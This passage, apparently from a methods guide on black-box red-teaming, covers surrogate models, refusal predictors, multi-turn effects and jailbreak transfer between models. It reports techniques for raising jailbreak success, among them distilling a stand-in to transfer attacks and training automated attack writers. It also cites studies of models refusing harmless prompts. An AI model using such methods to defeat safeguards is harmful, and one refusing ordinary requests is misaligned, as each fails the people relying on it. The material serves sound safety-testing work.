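The outcome changed between the refused and the accepted history in 119 of the 400 pairs. A surrogate given the question and the model but not the history would get at least one of the two replies wrong in each of those pairs, so it could match at most 681 of the 800 replies, or 85%. Some of the 119 changes must be random, because a model can answer the same input differently on two occasions. With the two histories equally common, the conditional mutual information is therefore between about 0.05 bits, the value implied by the overall compliance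 rates, and 0.30 bits, the value if none of the changes was random. Both values are well below the 0.53 bits in the worked example.

The effect goes beyond repeating an earlier decision about the same request. In a control experiment by Yang and colleagues, with 20 questions and histories of matched length, the models complied in 67 of 160 cases after a refusal, 108 after the assistant had accepted an unrelated request, and 123 after it had accepted the same one. History mattered much less for plainly harmless questions, which the models answered in 397 of 400 cases even after refusals. A surrogate is therefore most likely to need the history on borderline messages, where its predictions are also most useful.

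Conversation history can make some models more compliant and others less. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 60 requests, each for a critical opinion about a type of institution. Each model received each request ten times under each condition, always in the same words. A reply counted as compliant only if two judge models both labelled it compliant. The table gives the compliance rates of five of the nine models.

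| Model | No history | After a harmless question on the same subject | After a related request that the model was meant to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

With no history, Opus 5, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates, between 25% and 30%. After the related request, their rates were 66%, 14% and 2%. These models would therefore be poor stand-ins for one another in a conversation, although single-message tests would make them look interchangeable. If the three histories were equally common, a surrogate of Opus 5 given only the final message would predict about 35% compliance for all three.

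Even one harmless question and answer lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. However, Jordan chose requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in screening, and all 60 belong to one narrow type. On requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, no model's compliance rose significantly after the related request, and Opus 5's fell by 13.3 points. A team therefore can't use the effect of conversation history measured on one kind of request, or on one model, to correct results for another.

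Longer conversations show larger changes, but the causes are harder to identify. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests, using a second copy of each model to play a persistent user. A safety classifier labelled every reply. Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

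In this design, the user's messages changed as the history grew, so the later replies may have been less safe because of the accumulated history, because the later messages were harder to handle, or both. Salmani and Lewis point out that as the conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. This suggests that history played a part. But they also note that a message that looks safe alone can still pursue a harmful aim that an earlier message made clear.

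A common weakness of comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn benchmarks is that they change more than the number of turns. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *MultiBreak* that some categories of request look benign in single-turn tests but produce many more failures in multi-turn ones. However, they generated the prompts for the two kinds of test separately, so the wording changed too. The problem is milder in one experiment by Yang and colleagues, where compliance fell from 74.2% with no history to 57.2% after a dialogue about the same task, but the final message also had a different format.

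A multi-turn test can also find more failures simply because it gives the tester more attempts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared published testing methods under fixed limits on turns and retries, and found that the limits and the choice of judge substantially changed the methods' ranking. Before attributing a higher failure rate to conversation history, a team should check that the single-turn and multi-turn tests had the same number of attempts and the same judge.

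*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested the capabilities of 15 models by revealing complete task instructions piece by piece. It reports average drops in performance of 30–40% compared with giving the full instructions at once. When the same pieces were given in a single message, there was no comparable drop, so missing information could not explain the loss. A team that joins a tester's messages into one input, without the target's replies, likewise gives its surrogate a different task from the one the target had.

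### How many turns matter

If only a few earlier turns affected the reply, a short history would be nearly as good as a full one. Several studies suggest this is often true, though none tests it on a surrogate.

Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of later user messages in their set of real conversations could be answered from the message alone. Keeping only the last exchange, or replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, often produced replies as good as those written with the full history, while using about an eighth of the text. Deleting the whole history made the replies much worse.

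The judge compared the quality of the replies, not how closely they matched a target's. The users also asked ordinary questions, while a red team may deliberately write messages that depend on earlier turns. The 36.4% figure is probably too high for red-team conversations, but a team can check by labeling a sample of its own messages.

The five conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied are closer to red-teaming. They gave the model the same final reply each time but varied how many of the latest exchanges came with it. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, estimated how much of the reply the model represented as harmful. With one exception, the estimate changed sharply when the input grew from one exchange to two, and changed less after that. The model had produced an unsafe reply in all five conversations, and the probe does not measure whether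 the model decides to refuse. Still, the result suggests that the exchange just before the current message is the first earlier exchange to keep.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed the earliest messages from 111 successful five-turn tests and found that, on average, about half the messages were enough to reach the same result. The target wrote new replies to the remaining messages, so the experiment measures how many of the tester's messages mattered but not whether the target's original replies mattered.

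The target's own earlier replies can also affect its later ones. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded conversations with the same user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations on tasks such as programming and mathematics, the average score rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a smaller set of 264, it rose by 0.069 with the single word and by 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of the original reply, so the length of the history didn't explain the change.

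The same team also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version of the task. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation left the final outcome unchanged, but 63.7% of the conversations had at least one reply whose replacement improved the outcome. The few replies that mattered in each conversation weren't always in the same place, so a fixed window of recent turns will miss some of them.

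### How errors build up in a rehearsal

Keeping the history in the training data solves only part of the problem. The surrogate is trained on histories in which the target wrote every reply, but in a rehearsal the history contains the surrogate's own replies.

A surrogate with an independent 10% chance of error at each turn completes only 59% of five-turn conversations without an error. An error here means something like refusing where the target would have complied. Differences in wording don't count, because the wording will nearly always differ. The table extends this example and adds the pessimistic assumption that after one error the surrogate never returns to what the target would have said.

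| Turns in the conversation | Conversations with no error | Turns that match if the surrogate never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 74% |
| 10 | 35% | 59% |
| 20 | 12% | 40% |

If errors had no effect on later turns, 90% of turns would match regardless of the conversation's length. An ordinary fidelity test produces that 90% because it uses recorded histories from the target, so it does not measure how far the surrogate will drift in a rehearsal.

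Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for machines that learn a task by copying an expert, such as a program that learns to steer from a driver. They showed that errors compound, and that the upper bound on the number of errors grows with the square of the number of steps. According to the follow-up by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, a learner that errs on an average fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters can make up to T²ε errors over T steps when it acts for itself.

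The square comes from multiplying the chance of an error by the number of steps it can affect, both of which can grow with T. The total chance of an error over T steps is at most Tε, and in the worst case all of it falls on the first step. After an error there, the learner may face situations the expert never met and get all T steps wrong. For ε = 10% and T = 5, this means a 50% chance of getting all five turns wrong, or 2.5 wrong turns on average. The average is 1.3 if the 10% risk applies equally to each turn, as in the table, and 0.5 if errors don't spread.

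Later theory is more optimistic about the kind of training that language models use. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses learners that minimise log loss over whole sequences, as SeqKD does. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, it shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π| / δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded sequences, |Π| is the number of candidate learners that training chooses from, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much the learner's complete sequences differ from the expert's. Sequence length doesn't appear in the formula, so imitating longer conversations doesn't necessarily take more training conversations.

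With 200 conversations, though, the formula guarantees nothing for a language model. Even a small LoRA correction with 131,000 trainable 16-bit numbers allows 2^(2.1 million) different surrogates, which makes the right-hand side about 14,500, while the squared distance can never exceed 2. The result also assumes that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, which is unlikely given the capacity gap, and most targets vary their replies. It shows that quadratic growth isn't inevitable, but a team can't use it to predict how its own surrogate will behave.

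Errors spread less when a conversation can get back on course. Ross and colleagues show that if a single error adds at most u to the later loss, the total grows in proportion to uTε instead of T²ε. More than half of the replacements Li's team made didn't change the outcome, which is somewhat encouraging. But those conversations had already gone badly, and an unchanged outcome often meant that the model still failed the task. Recovery may be less common for refusals, where one early decision can affect everything after it.

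A surrogate that receives only the latest message partly avoids the problem, because its earlier mistakes aren't in its input. But a tester writes each new message in response to the surrogate's last reply, so an unrealistic reply still leads to messages that the tester would never have sent to the target. The choice is between a surrogate that ignores the history and makes the same mistakes from the start, and one that uses the history and may drift.

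### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to train on full histories. For five-turn conversations this takes little extra computing, since a team can process each conversation in one pass. It is harder to judge how much more data the surrogate would need. A full history contains many details unrelated to the reply, and with only a few hundred conversations the surrogate may learn to rely on some of them. Team Astro dropped the history partly because it feared its small model would handle long inputs poorly.

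Some evidence supports that fear. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) used 537 unsafe and 2,000 ordinary conversations to test a detector that looks for signs of unsafe requests in a model's gradients (the changes that training would make to its weights). With Llama 3.1 8B, the detector worked best on single messages and got worse as the researchers included more of the earlier messages. With Qwen2.5-7B, it worked best on the full history, though it was hardly better than chance. A gradient detector isn't a surrogate, but these opposite results suggest that a team should test how much history to include rather than follow a fixed rule.

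To run this test, a team can train one surrogate on messages alone and another on full histories, then compare their log loss on the same held-out conversations. If the full-history surrogate does better, the difference estimates how many bits of useful information it extracted from the history. If it does no better, either the history doesn't affect the target's responses or the team has too little data for the surrogate to learn the effect. A direct experiment on the target can distinguish these cases, but it requires more queries. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 81.0% and 57.8% compliance, a tester would need about 60 independent requests after each of two histories, or 120 queries in all.

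Calculating the loss only on the target's turns requires no extra resources. It matters most when a team adds rehearsed conversations to its training data, because including every reply in the loss would train the surrogate to imitate itself.

Instead of the full text, a decision predictor can use *history features*, a few facts about the conversation such as the turn number, whether the target has refused anything so far and whether the last refusal concerned the same subject. In the worked example, one yes-or-no feature that separated history A from history B would recover all 0.53 bits. The experiments by Yang and Jordan suggest that earlier refusals are a good place to start. Three yes-or-no features create only eight combinations, so 1,000 replies would provide 125 examples of each if spread evenly. However, the predictor can't use anything about the history that the features leave out.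 Features are also little use to a response imitator, which needs the code or text it has to continue.

None of these methods shows the surrogate what the target would do after one of the surrogate's own mistakes. For that, the team has to ask the target. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, that applies to surrogates as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on recorded conversations with the target.
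2. Let the surrogate hold rehearsed conversations.
3. Send the target the histories from those rehearsals, each with its latest message, and record what the target replies.
4. Add these replies to all the earlier data, retrain the surrogate and repeat.
5. Keep the version that does best on held-out data.

The surrogate then learns from the histories it actually produces. Under the conditions that Ross and colleagues set out, the number of errors grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The method outperformed earlier ones in a racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.*

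The expert in the two games could answer as often as necessary, whereas every answer a red team gets from the target uses up part of its query budget. Twenty rehearsals of five turns contain 80 replies that follow at least one of the surrogate's own, so getting the target's reply at each of those points would take 80 queries, or 40% of a budget of 200. The theory also requires more rounds as conversations get longer, but a team with few queries could run only one or two. The team can save queries by querying the target only on turns where the surrogate is uncertain or where two surrogates disagree.

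The procedure also requires an interface that accepts a conversation history with replies the target didn't write. Some programming interfaces allow this, but in an ordinary chat window the target always writes its own side of the conversation. Providers may restrict edited histories, as Anthropic has begun to do. Replies to edited histories can be used to train the surrogate, but not to estimate how often the target fails, because the target might never have had those conversations.

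## Predicting only whether the target will refuse

A decision predictor outputs only the probability of a refusal, so it can't drift off course as a response imitator can in a rehearsal.

### Why one decision is easier to learn

Predicting whether the target will refuse requires only one label per prompt, carrying at most one bit of information, while imitating a 300-token reply requires 300 predictions, most of them about wording. Training also concentrates on the behaviour the red team wants to know about, because the model can lower its loss only by predicting refusals more accurately. A model trained to imitate full replies can lower its loss by copying the target's layout.

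Researchers in AI evaluation call this kind of predictor an *assessor*. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines it as an external model that predicts a system's performance on individual tasks from features of those tasks, without running the system. Assessors can be simple. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' results are, includes basic assessors that turn each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, and feed it to a standard classifier. These assessors predict whether a model will answer correctly, but the same design can be used to predict refusals.

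This approach is simpler, but the team cannot use it to rehearse a conversation. A yes-or-no label also hides partial compliance, such as a reply that declines the dangerous part of a request and answers the rest. Partial answers matter more now that developers have changed how models decline. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for helping as far as it safely can. GPT-5 gave fewer outright refusals than o3 and more safe redirections and partial answers. With such a target, predicted compliance is weak evidence of a failure. A team can train the predictor on failures instead, but these are usually rarer than compliance, so the same number of replies will contain fewer examples.

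### Turning replies into labels

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect a refusal: searching for set phrases, running a ready-made classifier, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge. Phrase matching takes the least compute but can miss many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases, such as "I cannot", against human labels on 200 replies from 32 models. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The refusal rate would be 28.5% by the list and 47% by the human labels. A predictor trained on the list's labels would learn to treat many indirect refusals as compliance, and the team would waste queries on prompts that the target refuses indirectly.

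In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human labels on 90.0% of replies and a trained classifier on 96.3%. Phrase matching probably works better on some targets than others because models word their refusals differently. Ready-made classifiers can also miss refusals written in a particular application's style, so a team should label a sample of the target's replies by hand before choosing a method.

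The human annotators in that study disagreed most about replies that asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then offered partial help. *FalseReject* (2025) labels such replies "safe partial compliance", separate from direct refusal and full compliance. Its automatic judge matched the majority of nine annotators on 92.5% of 500 replies. Some replies need a fourth label. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the model Aya-23-8B refused far fewer prompts in Somali than in English, but it also complied with fewer (4% against 17%). Many of its Somali replies were too unclear to count as either. Labelling everything except refusals as compliance would have made these replies look like safety failures.

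An early refusal predictor shows how much the definition of refusal matters. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, sorted ChatGPT's replies into eight types, then reduced these to two labels. Of the 646 replies they counted as refusals, only 346 were outright rejections. Most of the others answered a different, more acceptable question. Another 21 disavowed an answer and then gave it anyway, which a red team might count as failures.

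Reuter and Schulze trained a classifier that recognised refusals in ChatGPT's replies with 96.5% accuracy. They used it to label the replies to 10,000 questions from Quora, then trained a second classifier to predict the label from the question alone. The second classifier was right on 75.9% of 985 hand-labelled questions, compared with about 69% for always predicting compliance.

### Training, threshold and calibration

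The predictor is often an *encoder*, a language model that converts text into numbers but doesn't generate any, with a single output added for the probability of refusal. The usual loss is *binary cross-entropy*, the log loss for a choice between two labels:

−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 if the target refused and 0 if it complied, and p is the predicted probability of refusal. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) uses this loss to train a classifier that recognises refusals in replies. A decision predictor uses the same formula but takes only the prompt and any history as input. If the team has several replies to the same prompt, y can be the fraction of them that were refusals.

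A few replies per prompt can give a good estimate of the average failure rate and still mislabel many individual prompts. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 prompts to two small models, five times each in one run and then 150 times each in another. The share of unsafe replies from Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply rose from 771 to 1,554. About half of the prompts that failed in the longer run had produced only safe replies in the shorter one.

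Once the predictor is trained, the team chooses a *threshold*, the predicted probability at which it will test a prompt. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but uses more queries on prompts that the target handles safely. A team with 135 queries available can set the threshold so that the predictor flags 135 prompts. If it wants a particular recall instead, it should choose the threshold using replies not used for training or the final test.

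A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match what happens, so that the target refuses 80% of the prompts with a predicted probability of 0.8. Screening requires only a good ranking, but a team that wants to estimate a refusal rate from the probabilities needs them to be calibrated. To check, the team sorts the test prompts into groups with similar predictions and calculates the *expected calibration error* (ECE):

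ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × | observed refusal rate in g − average prediction in g |

where n_g is the number of prompts in group g and N is the total. Small test sets make this figure hard to interpret. With 200 replies in ten groups of 20, and predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.07 by chance.

Balancing the training data, as Team Astro did, distorts the predicted probabilities. Suppose half the training examples are failures but only 5% of the real tests are. If the predictor gives a prompt a 90% probability of failure, the odds are 9 to 1. Multiplying them by the real odds of a failure, 0.05/0.95, gives corrected odds of 0.47, or a probability of 32%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the prompts.

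### A filter for finding false refusals

*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses decision predictors to look for *oversensitivity*, the refusal of harmless prompts. For example, a model might refuse to suggest ways to "kill time" on a flight because of the word "kill". The oversensitivity rate is the share of harmless prompts that the target refuses.

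The researchers built a separate predictor for each of 25 targets. They took 30,000 prompts from two public data sets, HH-RLHF and ToxiGen, and labelled each prompt according to whether the target accepted or rejected it. Phrase matching caught the obvious refusals, and GPT-4o-mini judged the other replies. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a small public encoder, for three passes through 90% of the data, keeping 5% for validation and 5% for testing. Training minimises the average over all prompts q of

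L( D(q), y(q) )

where D(q) is the predictor's output and y(q) is 1 if the target rejected the prompt and 0 if it accepted it. The paper does not specify L, but binary cross-entropy would be the usual choice.

The paper also gives no accuracy figure for the predictors. The 94% precision and 91% recall it reports come from a manual check of 500 automatic labels, so they measure how well the researchers recognised refusals in the targets' replies.

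Pu and colleagues used each predictor to select prompts that the target would probably reject and to estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. They then had GPT-4o-mini write new harmless prompts containing the most influential words, and kept those that the predictor classified as likely to be rejected. They could also train the next version of the predictor on the new prompts.

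The word analysis requires a model's weights, so researchers can run it on the predictor but not on a black-box target. It therefore explains only the predictor's decisions. The target may respond to different words, as the sentence-deletion tests by Chlenski and colleagues suggest.

The researchers calculated every oversensitivity rate from the target's own decisions, so these errors don't directly distort the replies behind the final results. If the predictor flags a prompt that the target accepts, the mistake wastes one query and the prompt counts as accepted. The error goes undetected if the predictor wrongly rules out a prompt. The resulting benchmark has 450,000 prompts, including a harder set of 30,000 that at least five models rejected. Gemma models refused the most, followed by Phi models, while two Llama models with 70 billion parameters refused the least. Because the researchers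 selected prompts to provoke refusals, the rates are useful for comparing models but overstate how often the models refuse ordinary harmless requests.

A small red team with a budget of 200 queries couldn't copy this procedure at full scale, because it uses 30,000 labelled prompts per target, 150 times that budget. Training a predictor on that many prompts saves queries only if the team has far more than 30,000 prompts to screen.

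### Asking the target to predict itself

A tester can also ask the target whether it would refuse a request, which requires no training. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested this with 300 requests, ranging from clearly safe to clearly harmful, on ten sensitive topics. Two paraphrases of each request brought the total to 900 prompts per model. The model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the request itself in a separate conversation with no record of the prediction. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals and partial compliance as compliance.

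The table gives the share of correct predictions, with requests grouped by how often the model actually refused them.

| Requests | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Refused 0–20% of the time | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Refused 20–40% of the time | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| Refused 60–80% of the time | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
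| Refused 80–100% of the time | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Accuracy fell sharply on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Each request had three wordings, so the group with refusal rates of 20–40% consists of requests that the model refused in one wording. Always predicting compliance would be right on two-thirds of those prompts, about as often as GPT-5.2 was and more often than Llama. The Claude models did somewhat better. Gondil also found almost no requests with refusal rates between 40% and 60%, and concluded that models are rarely truly ambiguous. But three wordings can produce only refusal rates of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the experiment could hardly have found any.

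Errors were most common on "likely harmful" requests. Sonnet 4 was wrong on 20.7% of these and on 9.0% of the "borderline" ones, which models almost always answered. In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal but then answered the prompt. A red team that skipped every predicted refusal would have missed all 60 answers, including any that were failures.

Confidence ratings helped with some models. When Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest rating, which it did for 85.4% of prompts, it was right 98.3% of the time. Llama was right only 76.3% of the time at the same rating, and its ECE was 0.216, compared with 0.017 for Sonnet 4.5. Llama was about as good as the Claude models at distinguishing requests it would refuse from those it would answer, but it predicted refusal too often. A tester could correct that bias in a trained predictor by moving the threshold.

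The results also depend on how a study counts partial refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 percentage points for the Claude and GPT models but by only 0.3 points for Llama. Accuracy for GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%.

For a red team with few queries, the biggest drawback of self-prediction is that asking the target whether it would refuse a request takes one query, the same as sending the request. This study used 1,800 queries per model, 900 for predictions and 900 for replies. Self-prediction could save queries if one question covered a whole conversation or many requests at once, but the study asked about each prompt separately.

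Asking about general rules takes fewer queries but gives worse predictions. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) asked four models to state their safety policies in 45 categories of harm, then checked whether their behaviour matched. The average match ranged from 24.5% for Llama-3.3-70B to 80.0% for o4-mini, which gave no testable policy in 13 categories. Refusals also depended heavily on wording, which a rule about a whole category would not capture. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful requests but only 23% of the reworded versions.

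A developer with access to the model's internal activations can predict refusals without asking the model for a response. In *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), a probe did this with 89.19% accuracy. Black-box testers can't use this method because they can't see the activations.

### What screening leaves untested

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 prompts with 50 failures, a predictor has 80% recall and wrongly flags 10% of the prompts the target handles safely.

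| | Target fails | Target responds safely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and sent to the target | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged and never sent | 10 | 855 | 865 |

About 30% of the 135 queries now produce a failure, compared with 5% (about seven failures) if the team picked prompts at random. These figures exclude the queries used to collect training data, and the team has not tested the unflagged prompts, which include ten failures.

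The predictor in this example is probably better than a team should expect. Broadwater and Broadwater trained theirs on the results of the first five replies per prompt, using embeddings and simple text features, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% contained only 25.4% of the failures that the longer run revealed for Qwen and 18.7% for the other model, Gemma 3n E4B. This task was harder than the one in the worked example because the prompts that failed most often had already been removed.

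Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures is much simpler than training a predictor, and it worked nearly as well on Qwen. The top tenth of prompts ranked this way contained 2.40 times as many hidden failures as a random tenth, compared with 2.54 times for the trained predictor. This suggests that much of what the predictor learned was to recognize prompts similar to failures already in the data. A prompt that causes an unfamiliar kind of failure is therefore likely to get a low score and go untested.

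Safety classifiers, which judge whether a prompt is harmful, can be much less accurate on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten of them on prompts from public data sets and on 145 newly written ones. The classifier with the best overall accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while another lost only 6.5 percentage points. The new prompts may also have been harder, so novelty may not explain the whole drop.

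*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports better results for a small classifier tested on harmful topics left out of its training data. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. The omitted topics came from the same data set as the training prompts, so the style of the prompts probably changed less than in Young's test. A predictor may be more accurate on new topics than on new writing styles. Predicting failures is also harder than recognising harmful prompts, because the predictor has to learn which harmful prompts the target will fail to refuse.

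Unfamiliar failures can matter more than their number suggests, because developers have often already seen the familiar kinds and trained against them, as the Nova defenders did between tournaments. If all ten missed failures in the worked example had the same cause, the team would report 40 failures and have no evidence of that cause.

To guard against this, the team can send the target a random sample of the unflagged prompts. A sample of 100 of the 865 would have about a 71% chance of including at least one of the ten failures. It would also give an unbiased estimate of how often the target fails on unflagged prompts.

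## Whether failures found on a surrogate carry over to the target

Screening saves queries only if the prompts that make the surrogate fail also tend to make the target fail. The *transfer rate* measures this:

transfer rate = prompts on which both models fail / prompts on which the surrogate fails

Precision is the fraction of the surrogate's failures that also occur on the target. Unlike fidelity, it ignores prompts that the surrogate handles safely, so one can be high while the other is low. The table gives two examples with 1,000 prompts each.

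| | Target that seldom fails | Target that often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Target's failures | 50 | 400 |
| Surrogate's failures | 20 | 50 |
| Failures they share | 2 | 50 |
| Agreement rate | 93.4% | 65% |
| Transfer rate | 10% | 100% |

The result in the last column resembles one from the early work on digit classifiers, where images designed to cause errors in inaccurate substitutes usually caused errors in the target too.

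A transfer rate should also be compared with the target's failure rate on all prompts. If a target fails on 40% of all prompts, about 40% of an unrelated surrogate's failures will transfer by chance. The first target in the table fails on 5% of prompts, so a transfer rate of 10% is only twice the rate expected by chance.

### Similarity between models

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports the largest comparison of transfer between language models. It covers 20 public models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The test inputs paired each of 313 harmful requests with each of 33 known types of *jailbreak* (an input designed to get past a model's safeguards), for a total of 10,329. Each model answered every input ten times, which gave about 2.1 million replies. An automated judge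 scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). An input's *strength* on a model is the average of its ten scores, and the input counted as successful if at least one reply scored 0.5 or higher.

To measure how similar two models were, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded their internal activations about four-fifths of the way through each model's layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. If G_S and G_T are the sets of neighbour links in the two models, then

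similarity = |G_S ∩ G_T| / |G_S ∪ G_T|

This is the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either model. It is 1 if every instruction has the same 100 neighbours in both models, and 50/150, or about 0.33, if half of each instruction's neighbours match. The instructions are harmless, so the measure doesn't depend directly on what the models refuse.

The researchers then checked how well an input's strength on one model predicted its success on a target model. They used the AUROC, the probability that a random input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the first model than a random input that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity was therefore a good sign that failures would transfer, but low similarity was only weak evidence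 that they wouldn't.

The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But only six of the 20 models were that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six were 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The researchers also chose the layer for measuring similarity because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship might be weaker on new models. They plot the relationship but don't give a correlation coefficient.

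A black-box tester can't calculate this similarity because doing so requires the target's activations. But Angell and colleagues point out that models in the same family have often learned from the same data or from one another, which makes a public relative of the target a reasonable first choice of surrogate.

A team with few queries should expect less transfer than this study found, because the study gave each input ten chances to produce a failure. An input that produces a failure in 20% of replies has an 89% chance of producing at least one failure across ten replies. For nearly one in five prompts, the scores of the ten replies ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

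### Distillation on harmless replies

Angell and colleagues also tested whether making two models more similar increases transfer. They trained three student models, each on a target from a different family. The training data contained the target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 refusals that the student had written before training, which were included to preserve its own safeguards. The researchers sent the target no harmful requests at this stage.

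Similarity rose most, from 0.28 to 0.42, when Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B. On average, the two models went from sharing about 44 in 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs, and hardly changed in a control experiment with students and targets from the same family.

To measure transfer, the researchers selected the inputs whose strength on the student was above a threshold, then averaged the highest scores those inputs got on the target. This average rose during training in all three pairs and at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. It was also higher for new inputs designed on the distilled student than for those designed on the original student. The paper shows the size of these gains only in graphs.

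This is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of 20 models, since the researchers changed the similarity themselves. It also suggests that a surrogate can come to share more of a target's failures without seeing any of its refusals. But which inputs are strong on the student can change as the student learns, so the averages before and after training may cover different inputs. The experiment also used only three pairs, with one training run each.

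The 52,000 queries are 260 times a budget of 200. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, so fewer replies might be enough, but even a tenth would be 5,200. The targets also had no separate filters. A student trained on harmless replies has no examples of what a filter blocks, so transfer to a filtered target could be much lower. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers as a defence because they think safeguards trained into a model's weights remain open to attacks developed on a distilled copy.

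Transfer also depends on the type of test. The 2026 conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that some types of input transferred far more often than others. It proposes that some inputs exploit ways of representing language that models share, while others exploit the quirks of a single model. A team should therefore measure transfer separately for each type of test it plans to use.

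### Tests written against a stand-in

A stand-in can also help train a model that writes new tests, as NVIDIA's researchers did in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. The test writer started as Qwen3-8B and received a reward when its tests made the training target fail. The three training targets were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12b-it and Mixtral-8x22B, and the two test targets were Qwen3-8B and Gemma.

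The writer with the best validation results had trained against Gemma. Its tests succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of failure it had trained on, compared with 33.89% for the untrained writer. On new kinds of failure, its tests succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with the untrained writer's 20.87%. Tests from a writer trained against Qwen3-8B succeeded more often on the new kinds, at 37.8%.

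The paper doesn't break these averages down by test target, so they don't show how much less successful a writer was against a model it hadn't trained against. The researchers say that, for familiar kinds of failure, training against other models carried over less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B, but they did not see this pattern for new kinds. A surrogate that works for one target may therefore be less useful for another.

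Neither test target was completely unseen, because the researchers chose the best version of each writer by its results on both. They used 100 validation prompts, so assuming one test per prompt on each target, each version took 200 queries to evaluate, which would be a small red team's whole query budget. Training took far more. The best writer went through 36,220 prompts three times, which required on the order of 100,000 replies from the training target, more than a tester could get from a model they don't control.

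The drop from 85% to 29.35% also has more than one possible cause. A language model judged the familiar kinds of failure, while fixed software checks judged the new ones. For some of the new kinds, both the trained and untrained writers scored zero because the instructions for writing tests no longer matched what the software checked for.

### Selection error

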